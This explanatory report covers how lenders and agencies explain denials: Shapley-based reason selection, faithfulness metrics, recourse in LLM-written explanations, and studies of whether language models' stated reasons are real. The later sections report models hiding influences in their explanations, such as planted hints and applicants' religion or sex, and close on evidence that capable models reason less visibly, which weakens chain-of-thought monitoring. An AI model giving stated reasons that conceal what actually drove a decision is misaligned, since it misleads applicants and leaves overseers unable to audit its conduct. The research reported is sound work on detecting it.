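Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. Readers can't tell where a simpler explanation is wrong, so even if it is right for 90% of cases, Rudin argues, they can't trust it for the case in front of them.

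This criticism applies most directly to LIME, which replaces the scoring model with a simpler one. Exact Shapley values add up to the applicant's real score, so they don't have quite the same problem. But they reduce a complicated calculation to one number per characteristic, and those numbers depend on the reference used.

Rudin also rejects the idea that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful variables, which most credit files contain. Lenders who prefer complex models can cite Pratama and Tseng's results on 6,517 test applications, which suggest otherwise. Logistic regression wrongly flagged 570 of the 5,095 borrowers who repaid, while the combined model flagged only 40. The combined model also missed fewer of the borrowers who defaulted (364, against 473 for logistic regression). If the lender refused everyone the model flagged, logistic regression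 would have turned away 530 more people who would have repaid, and a more accurate reason for the refusal would do little to make up for that.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to readable models, because Pratama and Tseng's logistic regression didn't sort each characteristic into bands before assigning points, as scorecards usually do. Banding lets a scorecard capture effects that don't follow a straight line. The results also don't favor maximum complexity, since a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, almost matched the five-part system. It wrongly flagged 44 good borrowers and missed 370 defaults.

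Newer readable models may close much of the accuracy gap with complex models. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each characteristic and adds up the results, so the lender can read each characteristic's contribution from its curve. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests in which this method performed about as well as complex tree-based models. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) presents a method that produces tables of points a person can add up by hand, with little loss of accuracy in many cases.

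Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) make the most developed argument for complex models in *Unpacking the Black Box*. They used US credit bureau data with more than 500 variables to study a regulator that can see only a simplified description of a lender's model. Without regulation, the lender would approve non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Requiring a simple linear model with a few variables narrowed that gap by only 1 percentage point and made predictions considerably worse. Allowing a complex model but checking the variables most closely related to group differences nearly eliminated the gap and kept predictions good.

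This is a strong reason against banning complex models to prevent discrimination. It doesn't settle what to tell a refused applicant, because Blattner and colleagues tested descriptions of how a model treats groups, not explanations of individual decisions. Their simple model was also much cruder than an explainable boosting machine.

A lender could find out whether a complex model is worth using for its own customers by training a good interpretable model on the same data and comparing how well the two predict. If the complex model predicts only slightly better, the lender gains little from it and is left with uncertain reasons for its decisions. If it predicts much better, the lender has a good case for keeping it, but must then show that its attributions accurately reflect how it scores applicants.

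A language model can reverse a sign even when the scoring model is readable, but a reviewer can easily find the error by looking up the points.

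## Which reasons should a denial give when several apply?

A lender may know exactly how much each factor lowered a score and still have to choose which ones to name. If it names the factors that account for most of the shortfall, it can leave out the one whose correction would help the applicant most. Naming that factor instead causes different problems. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that neither the statutes nor Regulation B clearly defines a principal reason, so several kinds of explanation could qualify.

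A model that drafts a denial directly from the rules and the case file itself selects which reasons to give, and it often gives only one true reason when the applicant needed to know several.

### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers have proposed many ways to measure which explanation is most faithful, and a lender might hope to use them to choose among reasons. Three of the best-known measures test different things. In the formulas below, s(x) measures how strongly the model supports its decision on case x. For a denial, a higher s means a stronger case for refusing.

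- **Infidelity** tests whether a feature attribution predicts how the score will change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the average of (φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))². Here I is a random change to the inputs, and φ·I is the change in score that the attributions φ predict. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** tests whether the named facts can support the decision by themselves. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define it as s(x) − s(x with only R), where R is the set of facts the explanation names. Lower is better.
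- **Comprehensiveness**, from the same paper, tests whether the decision depends on the named facts. It equals s(x) − s(x without R), and higher is better.

DeYoung and colleagues designed their two measures for text, where a tester can delete words. The income field in a loan application can't be blank, so a tester would substitute a reference applicant's income.

In the invented loan file, the applicant scores 600 and the reference applicant 660. Let s be the number of points by which a file falls short of 660, so s(x) is 60. Replacing the applicant's debt payments with the reference value raises the score to 666, so the comprehensiveness of debt payments is 66. The late payment's comprehensiveness is 6. Debt payments alone would lower the reference score by 70 points and the late payment alone would lower it by 10, so their sufficiency scores are −10 and 50. The notice that names the debts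 does better on both measures.

Infidelity is less clear-cut, because it depends on how the tester changes the file. Moving one characteristic at a time to its reference value changes the shortfall by 66 points for the debts, 6 for the late payment and −16 for time in job. An explanation that lists those numbers has an infidelity of zero, while the Shapley values (68, 8 and −16) do slightly worse, at about 2.7. But if the tester changes all three characteristics at once, the shortfall falls by 60 points, to zero. The Shapley values add up to 60, so their infidelity is zero, while the other list adds up to 56 and gets an infidelity of 16. Yeh and colleagues prove that several common attribution methods, including Shapley values, are each optimal for some way of changing the inputs.

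Shanklin and colleagues built a small model for which a different explanation is best on each measure. The model has four factors and gives a score of 20 when all are present. Each of the three explanations assigns numbers to the factors, and its two highest-ranked factors count as the reasons given.

| Explanation | Factors named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
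|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Removing factor 1 alone lowers the score by 12, far more than removing any other single factor. Explanation A reports all four individual effects correctly, so its infidelity is zero. But factors 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, so A has the worst sufficiency. Explanation C has the best comprehensiveness because removing factors 3 and 4 together reduces the score to almost nothing.

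This model behaves sensibly, since adding a factor never lowers the score. The example shows that the measures can conflict, but not how often they do on real credit files.

### What each measure assumes

Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreements to three choices that anyone designing a measure has to make:

- **Which comparisons to run.** A tester can remove the named factors, remove everything else, or change inputs at random.
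- **How to judge each comparison.** A good result might be a large drop in the score, a small one, or one that matches a prediction.
- **How to combine the results.** Most measures take an average. Some take the correlation between predicted and actual changes.

They rebuilt eight published measures from these choices. Some seemingly technical differences between the measures would change which reasons a notice lists. For example, comprehensiveness counts only changes that weaken the case for the decision, while another measure counts changes in either direction. In the invented file, ignoring direction would rank time in job, which helped the applicant, above the late payment.

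According to Shanklin and colleagues, the designers of these measures agree that a faithful explanation makes a correct claim about the model, but they differ over what that claim is. Listing "debt payments" as a reason could mean that the denial depended on the debts, or that the debts would have been enough to cause it. A test can give a definite answer only after someone decides which meaning the notice has.

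Shanklin and colleagues quote a more pessimistic study, which concluded that some of the measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They say the right measure depends on the explanation's form, its purpose and the rules that govern it. This narrows the options for denial notices but doesn't produce a single test. They examine only the choice of comparisons in detail, and leave the other two choices for later work.

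### The Wells Fargo procedure

Shanklin and colleagues apply this approach to a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for selecting reasons. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe it in enough detail for others to reproduce. The bank later applied for a patent, which doesn't show that it uses the method for its notices. The procedure has four steps:

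1. Combine closely related inputs into groups, such as several counts of late payments.
2. Choose an approved applicant, real or hypothetical, as the reference.
3. Take the difference between the two applicants' log-odds of default and divide it among the groups by Shapley values.
4. Name the groups with the largest shares.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of default, and adding about 0.7 to them doubles the odds. The software must score every mixture of the two applicants' values, so five groups require 32 files. Nair and colleagues consider the calculation practical for up to about 20 inputs.

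The demonstration used 50,000 simulated credit card customers with ten inputs each. The scoring model refused anyone whose predicted chance of default was above 25%. One refused applicant had a predicted chance of 29.4%. The length of their credit history accounted for 59.4% of the difference from the reference applicant, and recent credit inquiries accounted for 36.2%, so the notice would name those two.

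Grouping changes the reasons given to another applicant, whose chance of default was 85.8%. Before grouping, the two largest shares came from the number of accounts recently past due (31.3%) and the total amount past due (28.9%), so a notice with two reasons would have described the same problem twice. After grouping, late payments accounted for 75.7% of the difference and length of credit history for 30.2%, with small negative shares for balances and credit use. The notice would then give two distinct reasons.

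Grouping can hide which fact to name. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a card's balance, its limit and the share of the limit in use as one group, because any two of them determine the third. A large contribution from that group doesn't show whether the notice should cite a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the available credit.

The procedure also works better when the scoring model is constrained, as Nair and colleagues constrained theirs, so that more late payments or inquiries can never lower the predicted risk. Without this constraint, a faithful explanation of the score might be that the applicant lost points for having too few late payments, which no lender could defend as a reason.

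### Choosing the reference applicant

The reference applicant in the Wells Fargo demonstration had a much lower predicted chance of default than approval required: 1.6%, against a limit of 25%. The denied applicant's chance was 29.4%, which in log-odds is 3.24 above the reference applicant but only 0.22 above the limit. About 93% of the difference that the procedure explained was therefore between the reference applicant and someone who would barely have been approved.

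This affects what the applicant can learn from the notice. Inquiries contributed 1.17 to the difference, about five times the gain the applicant needed. Inquiries hardly interacted with other factors in this model, so the applicant would probably have been approved with fewer inquiries and no other change. But the procedure puts credit history first, which the applicant can lengthen only by waiting.

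Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cut-off, since the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. One method in the official commentary also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The options Nair and colleagues discuss include the nearest point at which the applicant would qualify, or the nearest such point reachable by changing only what the applicant can control. They warn that a reference that differs from case to case may be hard to explain to customers.

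A lender that compares refused applicants with people near the cut-off must still choose which people to use. Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov tested the effect of this choice in five simulations, each with 400 refused applicants. They compared each applicant with 50 randomly chosen people who had narrowly passed, and then with the 50 whose files the model treated as most similar. The leading reason changed for 32% of applicants. Using the true risk formula instead of the fitted scoring model changed it for only about 7%. Even with an almost perfect scoring model, a lender's choice of comparison group, which applicants never see, could therefore change the main reason given to about a third of those it refuses.

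### When the largest shares hide the best fix

Ranking factors by their Shapley shares has some problems that a suitable reference does not solve. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four adverse factors. A short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

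| Factor | Shapley share | Reduction if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 each. A notice limited to two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Yet lowering credit use alone would remove the whole joint effect of 4, which is more than the applicant could gain from correcting either named factor.

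If the applicant had missed the cut-off by 3.5, correcting credit use alone would have been enough for approval, but correcting delinquency or inquiries alone would not have been. Leaving credit use out of the notice would be especially harmful if the figure was a reporting error, because the applicant would see nothing in the notice to prompt them to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues show that a rule of naming the factors whose individual correction would lower the risk most also fails. Suppose the model adds 4 to the risk score if an applicant has a short credit history, high credit use, or both, and this applicant has both. Correcting just one would change nothing, because the other would still trigger the penalty. The rule would therefore give both factors a value of zero and might never mention either.

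The Shapley shares are 2 and 2 in both versions of the example, but an applicant needs to correct only one of the two factors in the first version and both in the second. Applicants can't tell from the shares alone which situation they are in.

The Wells Fargo procedure already scores every mixture of the two applicants' values, including the files with one, two or three groups corrected. The lender could therefore search those scores for the smallest set of corrections that would bring approval, without running the model again.

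That set is not always a good list of principal reasons. If the cut-off in the invented loan file were 605 instead of 620, removing the late payment alone would raise the score to 606, enough for approval. But the debts lowered the score by 68 points and the late payment by only 8. A notice that named only the late payment would show the applicant a real way to qualify but omit the main cause of the low score. To help the applicant, a lender could state the principal reasons first and describe the smallest fix separately.

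### A true reason and a second refusal

Recourse is a change the refused person could make to reverse the decision. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested whether explanations written by language models identify it. In one case, a family applying for public housing has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home suitable to live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone bars the family from admission.

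The language model Gemma-4-12B received the rules and the application, and wrote that the family's assets were over the limit. This reason was true, and the model cited the right regulation. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

This explanation has perfect sufficiency on DeYoung and colleagues' measures, because high assets alone are enough for a refusal. Its comprehensiveness is zero, because taking the assets away leaves the refusal in place. An explanation that cited only the home would get the same two results. Low comprehensiveness in such a case doesn't mean that the stated reason is false.

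In Arunkumar's analysis, a reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees a denial whatever the other facts are. An explanation gives recourse if and only if the changeable facts it cites include at least one from every reason.

If an explanation cites none of the facts that make up one of the reasons, the applicant can change everything it cites and that reason will still hold, so the denial stands. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts would reverse the denial, the remaining facts are enough to guarantee it, so they must contain a complete reason from which the explanation cites nothing.

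Arunkumar presents this as a restatement of a known result in logic, and uses it to predict from the rules alone when a correct explanation will fail. A single reason is enough only when it shares a fact with every other reason. The housing case has two reasons with no fact in common, so an explanation has to cite both.

### How often the explanations gave recourse

Arunkumar converted seven sets of rules into software that decides each case exactly. Three cover US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the other four control access to computer systems. The study used 420 invented cases, half with several reasons for denial and half with one. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations under various instructions. Another language model listed the facts each explanation cited, and the software checked whether any change to those facts could reverse the decision without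 changing what the person asked for.

In six of the seven systems, at least 95% of the denials with several independent reasons had no single correct reason that gave recourse. The exception was a set of access rules modeled on the software site GitHub, where all the reasons shared a fact about the user's role.

For denials with several reasons, checking whether an explanation was correct was almost no use in predicting whether it would help. Arunkumar measured this with AUROC, which is 1 when a check separates good explanations from bad ones perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. Checking whether the explanation gave a reason that the rules had triggered scored 0.49 on these denials. On single-reason denials, where citing the true reason is usually enough for recourse, the same check scored 0.93 for explanations written by the smaller models.

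Arunkumar also looked at the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full. In 37% of them, no change to the cited facts would have made the person eligible. For the model Gemma-3-12B, the figure was 79%.

The five frontier models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, gave recourse in 92% to 99% of the denials with several reasons, while the 11 smallest open models did so in 23% to 70%. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the rates for four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%. All of them did worse as the number of independent reasons grew.

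| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning on | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The last row is based on only 34 cases. When Arunkumar gave three frontier models more time to reason about these cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gained only two points.

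### What improved the explanations

The simplest remedy was to ask for every rule that caused the denial. This raised the recourse rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had started below 90%. Frontier models gained at most 5 points because they had little room to improve. The explanations became longer, and for 10 of the 11 small models they contained a larger share of irrelevant facts.

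Asking for advice was less effective, though a lender might expect it to work best. Arunkumar prompted three small models to write exactly what the person would need to change, and this had little effect on their results. A model that has identified only one reason will give advice about only that reason.

Supplying the reasons worked better than asking the model to find them. When the prompt included every reason the decision software had calculated, the same three models gave recourse in 95% of cases on average. Even a stronger model, Gemma-4-31B, did worse without the rules in its prompt, falling from 97% to 58% overall and from 100% to 15% on public housing.

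These rates overstate how useful the explanations would be, because an explanation counts as giving recourse if some change to the facts it cites would work, even if it never suggests that change. Arunkumar also applied the changes that the explanations proposed. When 13 models wrote directly to the person, their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of cases, although 37% to 95% of the same explanations counted as giving recourse.

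A language model can check for recourse if it is asked whether changing only the cited facts would reverse the decision. When Arunkumar asked this, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92. Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67, so a bank would have to test its judge on cases with known answers. Asking for a general rating was less useful. Three models acting as judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct or nearly correct, which did little to separate the useful ones from the rest.

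Some applicants can't change anything that would reverse their denial. When Arunkumar treated facts such as citizenship and age as fixed, this was true of 45% of the food assistance denials with several reasons and 86% of those for public housing. The study didn't measure whether the models would tell these applicants so.

These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't describe real applicants. Arunkumar also decided which facts counted as ones a person can change. The automatic reading of the explanations seems reasonably reliable, since it led to the same verdict as Arunkumar's own reading in 95% of 200 cases.

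### How far this applies to credit

Arunkumar studied rules that each deny a request outright, whereas a credit score adds up advantages and disadvantages. A borrower with several weaknesses may need to correct only one to pass the cut-off. The study's failure rates therefore can't be used as estimates for credit notices.

The condition for recourse does apply to a score with a cut-off, because it holds for any fixed decision procedure. In the invented loan file, suppose each characteristic can take only the applicant's value or the reference value. With debt payments at 45% of income, the best possible score is 606, below the cut-off of 620. The debts alone guarantee a denial, so a notice that cites only the late payment can't give recourse.

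The study is most relevant to lenders that combine a score with rules that automatically deny applicants who have, for example, a recent bankruptcy or an income below a minimum. An applicant who fails two of these rules is in the same position as the family applying for housing.

US credit law requires a denial notice to give the principal reasons, but not to tell applicants what they could change to be approved. The CFPB's guidance says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Arunkumar points out that if more than four rules each deny an application, a notice can follow this guidance and still leave the applicant without a way to get approved, because fixing every listed problem wouldn't be enough. The lender could add a sentence explaining that each listed reason was enough for a denial and that others also applied.

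## When a language model makes the decision, is its stated reason the real one?

On average, a language model's stated reasons are informative about how it decides. They are less dependable for a single decision, because they may leave out something that changed the outcome, such as the applicant's sex or religion.

### Why these explanations are harder to check

Arunkumar checked explanations against a set of rules, and the credit tests checked them against a scoring model's attributions. Neither check is possible when the language model makes the decision itself.

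*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) proposes training a language model to produce a decision and a short explanation together, and applies the idea to mortgage approvals.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that the size and secrecy of commercial models also make it nearly impossible to trace a decision through their internals. Asking the model again doesn't settle the question either. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations for identical input, and that asking for an explanation can itself change how well the model performs. A lender that gets a decision and then asks for the reasons in a new run may therefore receive reasons for a different decision.

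A tester can get around the problem by treating the language model as a scoring model. The tester changes the applicant's details many times, records each answer and computes SHAP values from the results. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, did this for three small open models on LendingClub loans, using about 440 model calls per applicant. The written answers from all three models were that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. But in Gemma-2-9B's predictions, high ratios seemed to raise the estimated chance of repayment.

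In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether each of 12 numerical loan characteristics had a positive, negative or neutral effect. Each model's answers matched the direction of its SHAP values for between 3 and 8 of the 12, while random guessing would match about 4. This is weak evidence about denial letters, because the questions didn't describe an applicant and so tested the models' general beliefs about lending rather than their explanations of particular refusals.

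The small models were also worse at predicting repayment than an ordinary tree-based scoring model. On the LendingClub loans, the best of them reached an AUROC of 0.67, against 0.73 for the scoring model. A lender that replaced its scoring model with one of them would have lost accuracy as well as a way to check the reasons for its decisions.

### Tests with planted hints

To test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, researchers can plant a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and see whether the model's answer changes when they remove it. If it does, the hint influenced the answer, and a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it. Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early test of this kind in 2023. According to Rastogi's summary, they showed that a model's step-by-step reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. *Are self-explanations from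 Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested several other forms of explanation and concluded that they cannot generally be trusted, because their faithfulness varied so much between models and tasks.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Their conclusion is the title of their paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined the working and the final answer separately in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of these cases, the hint was acknowledged in the working but not in the answer, and in 11.8% it was acknowledged in neither. The final answer therefore left out the hint about two-thirds of the time.

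An applicant would receive something like the model's final answer. A lender that also kept the model's written reasoning would have found most of the influences that the answer left out, but not all.

Planted hints are artificial, though a credit file could contain something similar, such as a colleague's note recommending refusal. The tests also work only when the hint changes the model's answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that this happens less often with newer models, so the tests have fewer cases to measure.

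### Asking a model what would have changed its decision

A model can also explain a decision by stating what would have changed it. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven models on simple predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. They ran each model on every combination of two to four characteristics, so they knew exactly where its answers switched.

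When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually gave one that worked, but it was often far larger than necessary. For example, when OpenAI's o3 was asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, most proposals didn't reverse the prediction. In the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task.

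Random variation in the models' answers doesn't seem to explain the failures. The researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, and 91% of its failed proposals failed under every wording.

In the invented loan case, a model could tell the applicant that paying off every debt would lead to approval, which would be true but unhelpful. It could also name a small reduction in the monthly payments and then refuse the new application after the applicant makes that reduction.

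### Rastogi's test of stated reasons

The film question described earlier was one item in Rastogi's study. Each item went through the same steps:

1. The model read a question and short profiles of four or six candidates. It picked one, then named a candidate it had ruled out and a fact missing from that candidate's profile.
2. Rastogi added a sentence supplying the fact to the rejected profile and asked the question again in a new conversation.
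3. As a control, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the rejected profile instead.
4. Rastogi repeated both edits on a third candidate that the model had not mentioned and whose profile also lacked the fact.

The added fact usually came from another candidate's profile, with the name changed. It didn't have to be true, because the model's stated objection was only that the profile left it out. The models always chose the most probable next word, and when nothing was edited they repeated their original choice in all 1,264 items.

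The main supported result comes from three models choosing among four candidates. In 25 items, the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate and the irrelevant sentence did not, while the reverse happened in 7. The ratio of these counts, 3.57, is the odds ratio (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). The result stayed significant after correction for the study's twelve comparisons (p = 0.021) and held when any one model was left out.

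So the stated reasons had a small effect. Those 32 items came from about 380, and in the rest the fact and the irrelevant sentence had the same effect on whether the model chose that candidate. That doesn't prove the other reasons false, because a rejection can have several sufficient reasons, as in Arunkumar's public housing case.

Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect an effect on the third candidate. If a model rules out candidates for lacking a fact, adding that fact for another candidate who also lacks it should help that candidate too. In the same run, only the fact moved the choice in 17 items, and only the irrelevant sentence did in 6. The difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.24).

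The table gives the odds ratio for each comparison, with the corrected p-value in brackets.

| Comparison | Three models, four candidates | Three other models, four candidates | First three models, six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, rejected candidate | 3.57 (0.02) | 1.67 (1.00) | 2.13 (0.15) |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, third candidate | 2.83 (0.24) | 3.25 (0.25) | 4.40 (0.02) |
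| Missing fact, rejected or third candidate | 1.89 (0.24) | 0.83 (1.00) | 2.04 (0.03) |
| Irrelevant sentence, rejected or third candidate | 2.11 (0.35) | 1.22 (1.00) | 4.00 (0.0008) |

With six candidates, the fact had a significant effect on the third candidate, but that result depended on one model, Mistral-7B. No run showed a significant effect on both the rejected and the third candidate.

In Rastogi's strongest result, from tests with six candidates, an irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when added to the rejected candidate's profile than to the third candidate's. The rejected candidate was often the model's second choice, so a small edit to that profile may have been enough to reverse the decision. A tester who only added the missing fact and saw the choice change could wrongly conclude that the stated reason was the real one.

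The irrelevant sentences were an imperfect control because they read less naturally than the added facts. In the third of items where the two were closest in fluency, the main odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. There was also a scoring error. In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, an early version of the software recorded a candidate the model had just rejected as the model's choice. If this had not been corrected, six comparisons would have been reported as significant instead of four.

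In about 32% of the specific rejections, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. Rastogi gives this figure alongside a pilot with three models and 40 questions, so it is only a rough estimate. The equivalent in lending would be refusing an applicant for lack of proof of income when their payslips are on file. A reviewer can catch this error by reading the file.

In the pilot, the models gave a reason of this kind for 21% of items without being asked and for 73% when asked directly. Their accuracy on the questions was the same whether or not they were asked for a reason. A lender has to give reasons, so it would always ask the model for them.

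The study tested small open models on encyclopedia questions, not on hiring or credit decisions. Rastogi concludes that even for those questions, nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original choice.

### Protected characteristics in loan and hiring decisions

Tests on loan applications have found that a model can change its decision because of an applicant's sex, ethnicity or religion and rarely give that as a reason. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, university admissions and up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A language model suggested characteristics that might affect the decision and, for each one, wrote two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in that characteristic. The researchers compared the decisions and checked whether the written reasoning cited the characteristic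 as a reason.

The two versions in one pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and refused the other, without citing religion in either decision. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the refusal, but wrote in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

A single pair could differ by chance, so the researchers compared how often decisions changed in each direction. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, which is about 92 more approvals in 2,500 applications. The model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. The table shows the characteristics that affected loan approvals but were cited by the models in at most 30% of changed decisions.

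| Applicants the models favored | Models affected | Difference in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| Ethnic minorities | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Members of minority religions | 1 of 7 | 3.7 points |
| Those with proficient English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| Those who wrote in a formal tone | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 points |

ECOA forbids lenders from treating applicants differently because of sex or religion, whichever group benefits. These effects are small enough that the debt ratio could still be the true reason for most refusals. But a compliance officer who read every explanation would find almost no sign of the cases where the protected characteristic changed the decision.

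A model missing from the table for a characteristic did not necessarily ignore it. The researchers' filter excluded many of Grok 4.1 Fast's results because the model mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the other models did. In some of those mentions, it wrote that the information was irrelevant to the loan, but such a disclaimer doesn't show that the characteristic had no effect.

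The automatically written versions also sometimes differed in more than the intended characteristic, although Arcuschin and colleagues removed 42% of the proposed characteristics for this reason. The model that searched the reasoning for mentions of a characteristic agreed with human readers on 84% of a sample, and tended to find too many. To test the whole method, the researchers instructed one model to secretly favor or disfavor certain characteristics. The method caught 34 of the 40 biases.

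Hiring studies have found larger effects. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added realistic details to the hiring task, such as the company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between racial groups or between men and women. Removing names and explicit labels from a file would not be enough to prevent bias, because models also inferred demographics from clues such as a candidate's college. The resulting bias did not show in their written reasoning.

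*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that language models favored female and Black candidates but penalized disabled ones. The study measured how much weight each characteristic had in the decision, not whether the models' explanations mentioned it.

### Leaving out an important factor

A model can also give true reasons and omit a stronger one. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the US bank BNY tested this by asking eight commercial models to choose one of 13 financial advisors for each of 100 synthetic clients. Each client profile had 18 characteristics, and the model listed the three it said had influenced its choice most.

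The researchers then changed one characteristic at a time to a very different value and recorded how often the choice of advisor changed. In 57.6% of responses, a characteristic that the model hadn't listed affected the choice more than at least one that it had listed. The rate was 58.1% when they instead kept one characteristic, blanked out the other 17 and checked whether the choice stayed the same.

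These rates probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. The researchers compared the strongest of 15 unlisted characteristics with the weakest of the three listed ones, and tested each edit only three times, so chance would produce some apparent omissions. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the differences between the models. On the blanking test, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 76% with reasoning switched off to 40% with reasoning at its highest setting.

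If a lender copied such a model's top three factors into a denial notice, it could omit a principal reason and so break the notice rules, even if every factor it listed contributed to the decision.

### Why explanations can still help predict decisions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* makes the strongest argument for these explanations. It tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from health, business and ethics datasets. Another model saw the first case and the tested model's answer, then predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without the explanation.

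If A is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and B the share with it, the score is (B − A) / (1 − A). For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they correct a third of the errors and the score is 0.33. The tested models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which also used human participants, reported a positive result too.

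This doesn't contradict the loan and hiring results. An explanation can help someone predict most decisions and still omit the factor that changed a few. Suppose an explanation cites only the debt ratio, but religion changes the decision in 4 of every 100 cases. Someone who relied on the explanation could still predict the other 96 correctly. The omission would barely lower the score on a test of average prediction, but each of those 4 cases would be discrimination under the law.

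Even the positive study found some misleading explanations. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predicting models gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men. The stated principle led to the wrong prediction because the pedestrians' sex had evidently affected the choice.

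The BNY study found a similar gap between averages and individual cases. Across all clients, how often models cited a characteristic closely tracked its measured effect (correlation 0.90). Within a single response, the order of the three listed characteristics had an average correlation of only 0.35 with their effects.

The type of task also matters. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* mainly used tables with a few named characteristics, so there were few possible causes for an explanation to name. In ordinary conversations, the cause can be a detail of wording that few people would think to mention. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a model that turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. A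 loan file with letters and free-text notes contains more wording that could have such effects than a table does.

An explanation can also help predict a model's answers without drawing on knowledge of how the model decided. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations by other models that had given the same answer were about 88% to 95% as useful as the model's own. The difference suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that other models lack. But most of the benefit came from what another capable model could have written from the case and the answer alone.

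### The model's own account as a legal record

A lender should not rely on a model's written reasoning as its legal record of why it refused an applicant, and doing so is likely to become riskier. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and concluded that as models become more capable, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

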